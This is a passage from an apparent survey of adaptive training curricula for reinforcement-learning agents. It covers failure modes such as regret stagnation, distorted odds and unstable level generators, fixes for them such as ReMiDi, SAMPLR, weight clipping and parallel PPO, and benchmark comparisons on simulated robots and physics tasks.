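Video made a large difference on two of the maps but almost none on the marine map, where the gaps between the top three methods are well within the margin of error. With Stalkers against Zealots, every method except the one with video stayed close to zero. On the mixed map, random tasks did better than the language model without video, so the language model's general knowledge was not enough by itself.

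The replay methods did worse than no curriculum on every map. This is only weak evidence against replay in general, because replay normally selects from thousands of levels and can change its selection after a single attempt. Here, replay selected a narrow range of tasks, and each curriculum had only 16 long blocks of training, so one bad choice used up a sixteenth of the training.

All of these teams used the same default training settings. Teams trained from scratch with the best known settings for each test map beat the video method on two of the three maps and roughly matched it on the third. But finding those settings took around 1,700 training runs per map, or roughly 100 times as many steps as one whole curriculum.

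The video model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and took up about 1 percent of the running time. It only had to choose from a finite list of existing tasks. The built-in AI's difficulty setting would have been a poor guide for ordering that list, because the levels were designed for human players, and setting 5 is harder for learned agents than setting 7.

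## How adaptive curricula fail during training

A curriculum can fail even when the teacher follows its rule correctly. The rule may favour levels from which the student has nothing left to learn, or teach the student the wrong frequency for some events. In very long runs, the student's network can also become worse at learning, which limits the benefit of even well-chosen levels.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

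Regret compares the student with the best policy for a particular level, and that policy can depend on information the student doesn't have. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) illustrates the problem with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one and at the right end in the other. The student can't see the goal, so the mazes look identical until it has chosen a side. It earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

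If the student goes left with probability q, its expected return is 2q − 1 in the left-hand maze and 1 − 2q in the right-hand one. The best return is 1 in both, so the regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. They always add up to 2, so no amount of training can bring the larger one below 1. The student reaches that minimum when q = 1/2.

Now suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

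| Level | Best return | Student's return | Regret now | Lowest regret training can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, goal on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T-maze, goal on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary maze, never solved | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

A teacher that maximises regret will split training evenly between the two T-mazes and never use the ordinary maze. The student's largest regret is already as low as it can be, so by the minimax-regret standard it has finished learning, even though it can't solve an ordinary maze. This failure is called regret stagnation. Its signs are that training has narrowed to a few levels with high, unchanging regret, while results on held-out levels stay poor.

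Scoring by learnability would not help, because these T-mazes get the maximum score, like any goal decided by a coin flip.

The problem appeared in experiments that gave robust replay exact regret scores. It trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes, and the student did badly on held-out ordinary mazes. In another test, the student had to pick the correct lever out of 64, earning 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The teacher could hide the answer, which changed the rewards to 10 and −10. Guessing at random on a hidden-answer level gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible-answer level can't exceed 2. Robust replay therefore chose hidden answers almost every time, and its student failed even when shown the correct lever.

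### Refined minimax regret

The proposed repair keeps the minimax-regret policy where it matters and then continues training elsewhere:

1. Play the ordinary minimax-regret game until it reaches equilibrium.
2. Fix the student's behaviour in every history of observations and actions that can occur on the levels the teacher has chosen.
3. Remove those levels and play the game again on the rest. The student may change its behaviour only in other histories.
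4. Repeat until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the student first learns to guess evenly in the T-mazes. The teacher must then choose ordinary mazes. As long as these look different from T-mazes, the student can learn to reduce its regret in them from 0.9 to 0 without changing what it does in the T-mazes.

The guarantee has a short proof. In each new round, the student could simply keep its old policy, so at equilibrium its worst regret on the remaining levels can't be higher than before:

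max over remaining θ of Regret(π_new, θ) ≤ max over remaining θ of Regret(π_old, θ)

The working algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates each round with its own replay buffer and a fixed amount of training. It solved every lever level where the answer was visible. On levels where the answer was hidden, it did as well as robust replay, with both succeeding about once in 64 attempts. Another experiment used four simulated robot bodies and included some levels that required an arbitrary action the student could not know. ReMiDi's students earned average walking returns of 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for robust replay.

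The researchers designed these environments to have irreducible regret, which they acknowledge has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that practical teachers approximate regret inaccurately, so they return to the same levels less reliably. Better approximations could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also needs to know which histories could have occurred on earlier levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their tests, but it would be hard in a complex simulator.

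ReMiDi's guarantee, like those of earlier methods, holds only if training converges. Monette and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with an objective that is strongly concave on the teacher's side, so the teacher has a single best response to any given student. They proved that their algorithm converges when the game between teacher and student is zero-sum, and it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

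### When training odds differ from real odds

A teacher can also mislead the student about probabilities. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides, for each level, whether the student should eat an apple or a banana. The student earns a reward of 3 for correctly choosing the apple, 10 for correctly choosing the banana, and nothing for a wrong choice. The apple is actually correct 70 percent of the time, but it is correct in 90 percent of the levels the teacher has chosen.

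| Odds that the apple is correct | Average return from apple | Average return from banana | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: 70% | 2.1 | 3.0 | Banana |
| Training: 90% | 2.7 | 1.0 | Apple |

The student learns to choose the apple, which is the best choice under the odds in training, but under the real odds it earns 2.1 per attempt instead of 3.0.

The rewards and the real odds come from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can't remove. A teacher that selects levels with high regret can distort the odds. If the student always picks the banana, only the apple levels have regret, so the teacher selects those. When the student switches to the apple, the banana levels have regret and the teacher switches too. This failure is visible during training because the student's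 choice keeps changing.

This bias arises only when the student can't work out the hidden fact from its observations. A teacher can overuse mazes with long walls without causing the bias, because the student can see the walls in front of it.

In the experiment, the student had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, before choosing a fruit. Robust replay did worst. Domain randomisation used the correct odds but had trouble with the longer levels, and its return levelled off at about 1. In the simplest repair, Jiang and colleagues drew the correct fruit at the real odds and let the teacher control only the rooms. The student then learned to choose the banana and solved more complex layouts.

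Fixing the odds has a cost when rare events need practice. A car that meets invisible ice on 6 percent of the road, for example, gets little experience of driving on it. The researchers' method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step, it does the following:

1. Use the real odds and everything the student has observed so far to calculate how likely each possible hidden state is.
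2. Draw one of those states at random and put a second simulator into it.
3. Apply the student's action there, and train on the reward and next state that result.

Suppose ice is on a tenth of real roads but on half of the training tracks, and the car has just slid in a way that is five times as likely on ice as off it. The chance of ice is now 83 percent based on the training tracks, but 36 percent based on real roads. SAMPLR uses the 36 percent figure. The student still gets into difficult icy situations more often, but it learns to act on realistic beliefs in them.

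The researchers trained drivers with each method and tested them on copies of Formula One circuits. The figures are mean returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Robust replay | Replay with real odds fixed | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Robust replay used less ice than domain randomisation did, even though one might expect a regret-seeking teacher to overuse ice and produce a timid driver. The researchers' likely explanation is that a good driver can earn more reward on a clear track, which leaves more room for regret there. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict without measuring it.

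SAMPLR needs the real odds and a simulator that can start from any state. In the driving experiment, the second simulator was a perfect model of the first, so the results don't show how well the method works with a learned, imperfect model. The teacher must also keep using every kind of level that occurs in reality, so SAMPLR would not prevent regret stagnation, where the teacher drops ordinary mazes altogether.

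### Why learned generators are hard to train

PAIRED trains a neural network, the generator, to build levels on which two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, perform differently. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* attributes PAIRED's poor results to the difficulty of training this generator. In the maze environment, the generator has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any reward, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped. Both students are also changing, so a level that worked earlier may no longer work.

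One failure is entropy collapse, in which the generator settles on a narrow set of designs. In one maze experiment, PAIRED's mazes became emptier as training went on, and the protagonist did worse on test mazes. The protagonist can also fall permanently behind the antagonist, as happened in car racing, where the generator made simple tracks that suited the antagonist. The performance gap between the two students remained large, so the generator kept being rewarded for the same kind of track. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive around tracks that were easy for the antagonist.

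*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator cannot train the protagonist any further.

The 2023 work on stabilisation proposes two main repairs. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and the students for keeping their choices varied. Behaviour cloning has the protagonist copy the antagonist, which has already solved the level, by adding a penalty to the protagonist's usual training loss:

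loss = usual loss + average of D_KL(π_antagonist ‖ π_protagonist)

D_KL measures how much the two students' action probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

The researchers trained students on mazes with 25 blocks and tested them on 12 harder ones, with five runs per method:

| Method | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
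| PAIRED with one-way or two-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 39% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 59% |
| Robust replay | 64% |

Cloning alone didn't help, perhaps because the generator kept producing a narrow set of mazes and the two students were about equally good. Cloning was more useful in car racing, where the protagonist had fallen far behind. There, two-way cloning with an entropy bonus clearly beat robust replay. When the number of blocks in the maze varied from 0 to 60, the entropy bonus alone worked best. The bonus is therefore the more reliable fix, while the value of cloning depends on whether one student has learned something the other hasn't.

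*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tackles the delayed reward. Its generator, DEGen, fills in each part of a maze only when the student is about to see it. DEGen can then get a reward for each part based on how the student does next, instead of one reward for the whole maze. It also doesn't generate areas the student never sees.

On 13 by 13 mazes, DEGen roughly matched the replay methods, while a generator that built the whole maze in advance did far worse than all the others. DEGen did better than replay when mazes could contain a key and a locked door, and its lead grew in larger mazes. Random generation rarely puts the door where it blocks the route, so replay has few useful levels to find. But DEGen took about four times as long to train as the replay methods, which the comparison didn't reflect because it counted only the student's updates.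 DEGen also needs information about which parts of the level the student can see, which is easy to get in a grid and harder in a 3D world.

### Students that become worse at learning

In all the cases so far, the fault lies in the levels. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what happens to the student's network. The experiments used Kinetix, a simulator that generates two-dimensional physics tasks from shapes, joints and thrusters. Small levels have up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, Medium up to 9 shapes and 2 joints, and Large up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. The main experiments trained students with prioritised level replay for two billion steps, with five random seeds per setting.

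The researchers tracked several measures of the network's condition, three of which stood out:

| Measure | What it indicates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network's weights | How much a typical update can still change the network | Grew in every setting, most in Large |
| Rank correlation between value estimates and actual returns | Whether the network can tell better situations from worse ones | Deteriorated most in Large |
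| Effective rank, the number of dimensions that capture 99% of the variation in the network's internal features | How differently the network represents different situations | Fell most sharply in Large |

An update of a given size has less effect as weights grow. Adding 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 percent, but a weight of 1 by only 1 percent. It may be more serious for a curriculum when the network stops ranking situations correctly by value. If three situations lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3 but the network estimates 2, 3 and 1, the rank correlation is −0.5, and the network rates the best situation as the worst. Many teachers score levels using these estimates, so a deteriorating student can also distort the choice of its next levels.

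In Large, the levels had a high positive value loss but low learnability and a low student solve rate. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compare this to regret stagnation, but they did not show that the regret was irreducible. They suggest that the student may have lost some of its ability to learn from those levels. The comparison is also uncertain because they describe positive value loss as the replay score in the text but list maximum Monte Carlo in their settings.

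### Clipping weights and predicting value in categories

The researchers then changed how the student learned but kept the same curriculum rule, network architecture and number of environment steps. They tried several established techniques and chose two.

Weight clipping limits the size of the weights in the critic, the network that estimates value. After every update, weights above a limit c are set to c, and weights below −c are set to −c. The limit needs some tuning. Scaling the clipping range by 2 or 4 worked about equally well, while scaling it by less than 2 worked worse and scaling it by 8 worked much worse.

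The other technique, called HL-Gauss, changes how the critic predicts value. An ordinary critic outputs one number and trains on the squared error, so an error of 10 produces ten times as strong a correction as an error of 1. With HL-Gauss, the critic divides the range of values into 51 bins and predicts a probability for each. Its value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. HL-Gauss turns the training target into a narrow bell curve spread over nearby bins, and the critic learns to match it. The correction to each bin's output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which lies between −1 and 1, so one surprising return can't produce an extremely large correction there.

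Together, the two techniques raised solve rates and returns in all three settings. They also limited weight growth and improved the value estimates. In Large, clipping alone accounted for most of the gain, and adding the other technique did not consistently help. The benefit persisted in longer training. When training on Small levels continued from two to five billion steps, the unmodified student's return fell while the stabilised student's kept rising.

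The techniques also helped students trained with Sampling for Learnability, ACCEL and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation has no adaptive teacher, so its improvement suggests that much of the problem may come from long reinforcement learning in general. In a direct comparison, replay did produce larger gradients, less varied features and poorer value ordering than domain randomisation, but also higher returns.

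Obando-Ceron and colleagues show that the combined change to the student improves results under the same curriculum rule, though they tested it in only one simulator and with one training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They do not claim that adaptive replay damages the student, that weight growth directly causes poor performance, or that preserving varied features produces the gains. The last claim would be hard to defend because the stabilised students in Small and Medium earned more than the unmodified ones despite ending with a lower effective rank.

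### A million parallel environments

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation for plateaus in Kinetix. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes many small updates using that batch, then collects a new one. If the policy changes too much between batches relative to how noisy they are, it keeps overshooting instead of settling.

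A one-dimensional example shows the same difficulty. Suppose an algorithm minimises x² by repeating x ← x − η(2x + noise), where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With a step size η of 0.5, x keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing η to 0.05 cuts this to about 0.11, but x approaches the minimum much more slowly. Keeping η at 0.5 and averaging 16 times as much data per step cuts the standard deviation to about 0.13.

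Beukman and colleagues tested the explanation on 512 simulated walking tasks. When they strengthened the penalty for moving away from earlier policies in a student that had plateaued, the student immediately began to improve again. Weakening the penalty in a successful student lowered its performance to the plateau. These interventions are stronger causal evidence than a correlation between a measurement and poor performance.

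More parallel environments provide more data per batch and, in PPO, reduce the effective step size. Researchers training agents in Kinetix with Sampling for Learnability raised the number of environments from the default 2,048 to just over a million, across 128 graphics processors. With 2,048, performance levelled off before ten billion steps and then declined. With a million, it kept improving up to a trillion steps, over three seeds. Searching through more candidate levels did not prevent the plateau by itself. Lowering the learning rate did, but made training impractically slow. Part of the benefit may come from variety, since nearly every parallel environment contains a different level.

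Obando-Ceron and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but they trained for far fewer steps. In their tests on Small levels, with training held at two billion steps, going from 2,048 to 4,096 environments brought little further gain. A million environments running for 256 steps each use about 268 million steps per batch, so two billion steps would cover only seven batches, while a trillion would cover about 3,700. Massive parallelism therefore makes sense only with an enormous number of training steps, which is consistent with Beukman and colleagues' finding that the best step size shrinks as training gets longer.

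Weight clipping and HL-Gauss need much less compute than parallelism and still helped with only 128 environments. They act on the critic's weights and predictions, while parallelism makes each policy update more reliable, so combining them with parallelism could well work. But the students stabilised this way trained for at most five billion steps, and it is unknown whether they would still have an advantage at a trillion.

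## What comparisons show about generalisation

A curriculum is meant to make the student better at levels it has never seen. Published comparisons disagree about which curricula do this best, and some find no advantage over random sampling. The disagreement comes partly from the methods and partly from how researchers choose test levels, measure the amount of training and pick baselines.

### Random levels, designed levels and worst cases

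The simplest test uses new levels from the generator that supplied the training levels. Researchers can draw thousands of them, so the average success rate is precise, but it mostly reflects performance on the kinds of level the generator produces most often. If nine in ten random mazes are easy, a student that solves all the easy ones and none of the hard ones still scores 90 percent.

Hand-designed levels, such as labyrinths or staircases, test whether the student's skills carry over to structures that random generation rarely produces. Sets of these levels are usually small. Rutherford and colleagues object that they are arbitrary and don't test a central claim of regret-based methods, that the student will cope with the worst solvable levels.

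Their alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average success rate on the student's own worst levels:

CVaR_α = mean of p(θ) over the α percent of levels where p(θ) is lowest

Here p(θ) is the student's success rate on level θ. With α = 100, this is the ordinary average. Suppose one student succeeds 90 percent of the time on each of ten levels, while another always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Both average 90 percent, but on the worst 10 percent of levels the first scores 90 percent and the second scores zero.

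Success on the worst levels is easy to underestimate, because a student can fail a level through bad luck. Suppose a student has a true success rate of 50 percent on every level and attempts each one four times. By chance, it fails all four attempts on about 6 percent of levels and succeeds only once on another 25 percent. If researchers use these attempts both to pick the worst quarter of levels and to measure success on them, they get 19 percent instead of 50. They can avoid this error by picking the worst levels with one set of attempts and measuring success with another. Rutherford and colleagues do this with 10,000 solvable levels and ten attempts on each.

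### Matched budgets and simple controls

A fair comparison gives every method the same budget, but methods given the same number of training updates can still differ in simulation steps and computing time. Robust replay, for example, plays new levels only to score them. In the single-robot version of the JaxNav simulator, it made as many training updates as domain randomisation but used twice as many simulation steps, and a run took 84 minutes instead of 42. Li and colleagues criticise current UED methods for assuming that the teacher and student can interact without limit.

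ACCEL, which edits useful levels, usually starts from very simple ones. If it beats uniform random sampling, the cause may be the editing, the replay or just the easy start. A control that samples easy levels at random, regardless of the student's performance, can help separate these explanations.

*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* uses a similar control for task order. It compares a generated sequence of six environments with random sequences of the same length, both unsorted and sorted by complexity. The generated sequence led to 100 percent success at all three training budgets, from 10,000 to 100,000 steps per environment. The random baselines averaged 63 percent even with the longer training. The sorted random sequences still did worse than the generated one, so the result depends on which environments the sequence contains as well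 as on their order.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas built easy-level controls into a large benchmark, released that October. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with each of fourteen curricula, using five random seeds per combination, or 350 runs in total. The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which was built at a Polish university. The curricula changed only the training levels, while the learning algorithm and its settings stayed the same.

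A level is a patch of terrain described by eight numbers, which set its slope, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. Difficulty d moves each number away from its value on flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

A level with a 16-degree slope at full difficulty (d = 1) has a 4-degree slope at d = 0.25. The policy can't see the terrain. A robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends up at least a set distance from its starting point.

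Ordinary domain randomisation draws levels at full difficulty. One control draws them only at d = 0.1, and another draws a random difficulty for each level. Neither control takes the robot's performance into account.

The benchmark also includes a curriculum adapted from standard practice in legged robotics. It keeps 256 terrains for the whole run and changes the difficulty of each one in steps of 0.1:

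1. Start each terrain at a random difficulty between 0 and 0.5.
2. Train 32 copies of the robot on it.
3. If at least half succeed, raise the difficulty by one step.
4. If they fail and cover, on average, less than half the distance they were told to walk, lower it by one step.
5. When a terrain passes the top difficulty, give it a new one at random.

This teacher needs only a success test and a distance measurement. It has no buffer of past levels and no estimate of regret.

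Gilewicz and colleagues tested the robots on random levels and on seven families of structured terrain that no curriculum used in training, including stairs, trenches and waves. These are the average success rates for Go1:

| Curriculum | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Held-out terrain | Random levels, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 3.9% |
| Easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 13.2% |
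| Random difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| Success-driven terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 19.1% |
| Robust replay of uniform levels | 45.9% | 38.3% | 8.3% |
| The same, scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 10.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 16.0% |
| ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 17.5% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 4.1% |

Training only on easy levels, with no adaptation, raised success on the gentler random levels by almost 27 points. ACCEL beat uniform randomisation by about 19 points on the same test but did worse than the easy-level control. Without that control, readers might have credited all 19 points to replay and editing.

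The easy-level control also did better than uniform randomisation at full difficulty, even though uniform randomisation had trained on such levels. Its lead is therefore not just a result of testing at d = 0.25, which is closer to the difficulty it trained on. A robot that keeps falling over probably learns little about walking, so hard terrain is a poor place to start, even for a robot that will face it later.

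Adaptation did help on Go1, though. Robust replay chooses from the same full-difficulty levels as uniform randomisation, so its advantage of 11 points on random levels and 8 on held-out terrain can't come from an easy start. It did this with fewer training updates, because the attempts it used for scoring counted towards its budget. On random levels, it also had a significant advantage on Barkour, but not on the other three robots.

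The terrain curriculum and the random-difficulty control both use a range of difficulties, but only the terrain curriculum adapts to the agent's success. On Go1, the two were almost equal on random levels, but the terrain curriculum led by 3.3 points on held-out terrain. On Barkour, it led by about 24 points on random levels and 9 on held-out terrain. On W01-TEK, it had no clear advantage on either test. The two methods also differ in whether they reuse terrains, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adaptation.

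Go1's scores on random levels are also close to a ceiling. Some test commands make the robot turn, so even a perfect walker would end up far enough from the start to succeed only about 70 percent of the time. Methods that score above 60 percent therefore have little room to differ, and the held-out terrain is a better place to compare them.

### No curriculum led everywhere

The best curriculum changed with the robot, and on three of the five robots it also changed with the test:

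| Robot | Uniform randomisation on random levels, d = 0.25 | Best on those levels | Best on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | ACCEL with larger edits, 91.2% | ACCEL with larger edits, 59.0% |
| Go1 | 34.9% | ACCEL with learning progress, 64.0% | Terrain curriculum, 45.8% |
| Go2 | 20.0% | Terrain curriculum, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour | 20.9% | Terrain curriculum, 60.1% | Replay with learnability, 45.2% |
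| Spot | 14.9% | PAIRED with two-way cloning, 17.9% | PAIRED with two-way cloning, 23.2% |

The biggest reversal was on Barkour. Replay with learnability solved only 31.1 percent of the random levels, about half as many as the easy-level control, but beat that control by 45.2 to 28.3 percent on held-out stairs, slopes and trenches. A researcher who tested only on random levels would have rejected the method that did best on the held-out terrain.

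PAIRED with two-way cloning, in which its two students copy each other, scored highest on both Spot tests, random levels and held-out terrain, but had a success rate of only 0.2 percent on Go2. Its lead on Spot's random levels means little because all fourteen curricula were within 3.8 points of each other, but on held-out terrain it was well ahead of most of them.

Gilewicz and colleagues also counted how often each curriculum's average was the best or not significantly below the best. Over 20 combinations of robot and test, this was true of the terrain curriculum 13 times and of ACCEL 11 times. It was never true of uniform randomisation or of robust replay with its usual score.

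These counts are only a rough guide. An erratic method can qualify because its results are too noisy to show that it is worse. On W01-TEK's random levels, PAIRED with two-way cloning qualified with an average of 70.3 percent and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while the easy-level control averaged 90.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points and did not qualify. The researchers also didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, so some of the significant differences are probably due to chance.

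Longer training could change the order too. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising when training ended at a billion steps.

### Where Sampling for Learnability helped

In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues compared their method, Sampling for Learnability, with domain randomisation, replay and ACCEL in four settings. The method repeatedly tests a large set of random levels and trains on those with the highest learnability.

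In Minigrid, a simple maze environment, most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by people, but Sampling for Learnability did significantly better on each agent's worst random mazes. Halving the maximum number of walls from 60 to 30 made the methods perform very similarly on the worst mazes too, because choosing training mazes helps little when random sampling rarely produces difficult ones.

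Single-robot JaxNav gave a similar result on random levels. Average success rates were close because every method solved the vast majority of levels, but Sampling for Learnability had a clear advantage on the worst ones. It kept that advantage when the maps had fewer obstacles, probably because steering a robot around even a few obstacles is hard. It also did better than the earlier methods on a set of challenging designed maps.

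The earlier methods failed most strikingly when four robots had to cross the same map, where neither replay nor ACCEL beat domain randomisation. Sampling for Learnability outperformed all of them, both on random maps with four robots and on designed maps with one to ten robots.

In XLand-MiniGrid, the students trained on a set of three million tasks with hidden rules. Sampling for Learnability beat replay and domain randomisation both on average and on the worst tasks, in the same computing time as replay. (ACCEL can't edit these tasks, because they come from a fixed database.)

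The tasks the curriculum selected had fewer rules than average throughout training. Given this and the quadruped results, simpler tasks may account for some of the gain. A control that draws tasks with few rules at random would test this, but the comparison didn't include one.

Rutherford and colleagues tested the score separately from the rest of the algorithm. Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability improved the older methods' performance, but the full Sampling for Learnability method still did best. Its advantage therefore seems to come from both the score and regularly testing a large set of new levels. The quadruped benchmark tested only the score, inside a replay buffer, so its mixed results for learnability are not a direct replication.

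### Zero-shot results in Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training can produce a general agent for two-dimensional physics tasks. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Depending on the level, it controls a car, a walking robot, a robot arm or a random assembly of parts. The researchers trained agents on random levels for five billion steps, then tested them on 74 levels designed by people.

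With Sampling for Learnability, the student solved most of the small designed levels without any practice on them. It solved fewer medium-sized ones, and on large levels it improved slowly and unevenly. Domain randomisation did worse at every size. On large levels it did worse than a policy that acted at random, although its success rate had risen during training. Large random levels are more likely to be impossible, so a student that trains on all of them gets less experience it can learn from.

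Replay and ACCEL did not significantly outperform domain randomisation on the medium or large levels. Both scored levels with maximum Monte Carlo, the regret approximation that in JaxNav mostly selected levels the agent had already mastered, so the problem may be the scoring method rather than replay or editing themselves.

Another experiment compared the effects of the curriculum and the network's input. The standard input lists the shapes, joints and thrusters as separate objects, which makes learning easier than one long list of numbers does. A student given the long list and trained with Sampling for Learnability still did better than one given separate objects and trained with domain randomisation.

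To test what the general agent had learned, the researchers also placed the goal out of reach at the top of the level, so the best the agent could do was move directly underneath it. It did this very well with a car and with a body driven by thrusters, and somewhat less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, its position still followed the goal's, but more loosely. This is good evidence that the agent had learned something general about purposeful movement, since a policy that had only memorised particular machines should have failed with random ones.

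### Fine-tuning on one level

General training can also be useful when the agent can't solve a new level immediately. Matthews and colleagues took an agent trained on medium-sized random levels and fine-tuned it separately on each large designed level. They compared the fine-tuned agents with new agents trained only on the same level. Across the whole set, the fine-tuned agents did better. On difficult versions of a hopping and a walking robot, fine-tuning produced competent solutions, while training from scratch did not consistently do so. However, fine-tuning was slower than training from scratch on one level with a thruster and large obstacles.

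In another level, a car has to jump over a gap. It must first drive away from the goal to build up speed, but the reward penalises moving away. Agents trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level reached the goal in about 5 percent of attempts. Further training could reinforce these successes, and the agent soon solved the level reliably.

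The researchers found this kind of rescue on only 2 of the 74 levels, and the result for the car comes from a single pre-trained agent. The comparison also doesn't count the five billion steps of general training towards the fine-tuned agents' total. That is reasonable if the same agent will be reused for many later tasks, but less so if someone wants to solve only one. Because the fine-tuned agents were compared with agents that had no general training, these results support broad training as a whole rather than a particular way of choosing levels.

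### Uniform sampling, filtering and replay in XLand 2.0

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports a much larger experiment from 2023. The Adaptive Agents Team compared uniform task sampling with robust replay and with the no-op filter, which checks whether the agent performs differently from a policy that does nothing. Both adaptive methods strongly outperformed uniform sampling on held-out tasks, on the first trial and after several. Replay also beat the filter, especially when the agent had many trials.

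The advantage over uniform sampling remained when the team measured progress by computation instead of training steps. On this measure, the filter was slightly ahead of replay early in training, perhaps because it tests each task ten times and so finds better tasks at first, but replay later overtook it.

Both methods began with simpler tasks and moved to more complex ones as the agent improved, although neither had a rule for increasing complexity. The experiment had no control that sampled only simple tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the tasks to the agent.

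The team used only one random seed in this and its other ablations, explaining that results had varied little between seeds. The large gap between uniform sampling and the adaptive methods is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between filtering and replay is less certain.

### Task variety, task complexity and model size

The same team tested task variety separately from the curriculum. They trained all the agents with the no-op filter, but drew tasks for some from a pool of 200 million and for others from one of 25 billion. The larger pool led to higher scores for networks of the same size, especially on the harder part of the test set. The benefit was also greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that larger networks overfit more easily to a limited pool.

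A pool of 200 million tasks could still be too small if the same worlds and games recur too often. The agents can't have run out of tasks, because the filter plays each accepted task for 30 episodes, or roughly 20,000 steps. Even the team's longest run, 100 billion steps, would be enough for only about five million tasks, a small part of either pool. But the smaller pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, while the larger one combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. An agent that trains on the smaller pool therefore sees each world about 12 times as often and each game 10 times as often. The number of distinct worlds and games is probably a better measure of variety here than the number of possible combinations.

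To study task complexity, the team compared the usual varied terrain with an empty room. The room had 5,000 starting arrangements, which kept the number of tasks about the same. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the Transformer, the main part of the network, had more than 42 million parameters. With varied terrain, performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in that experiment. A large network may therefore need complex tasks as well as a large number of them. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because each group of agents began by imitating a different pre-trained agent.

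The team trained networks of seven sizes, from 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters. With the same number of training steps, larger networks scored higher, particularly after several trials. When total computation was equal, the best size was around 57 million parameters. That computation allowed 97 billion steps with the smallest network but only 5 billion with the largest. When the team counted only the computation for training updates, and not for acting in the simulator, larger networks again did better.

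Each of these experiments changed one factor, but their other settings differed, and the team warns against comparing scores across experiments. The results show that the curriculum, the variety of tasks and the size of the network can each affect performance, but not which contributed most to the final agent.

Successful applications raise the same difficulty. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a single policy flew racing drones around unseen tracks, in simulation and on real hardware, without further training. Its training combined many varied tracks in parallel, informed task generation, adaptive task switching and regularisation. The flights are strong evidence that this combination can produce a policy that generalises, but they don't by themselves show how much the adaptive switching contributed.

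### Why the results conflict

The range of training levels explains much of the gap between uniform randomisation and curricula. Gilewicz and colleagues chose their terrain ranges using the robot W01-TEK, so that uniformly sampled levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for it. On W01-TEK's gentler random levels, uniform randomisation came within 7 points of the best curriculum. Levels at full difficulty were much harder for the other four robots, and the best policies solved at most 5 to 19 percent of them. Uniform randomisation fell far behind on these levels for Go1, Go2 and Barkour. Results for combined instructions and mazes fit this pattern, as domain randomisation caught up once most of the sampled problems were solvable.

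A level range can also be too narrow for selection to matter. This is probably why neither replay nor Sampling for Learnability beat ordinary training in the 2026 Craftax experiments, where they could choose only among random seeds.

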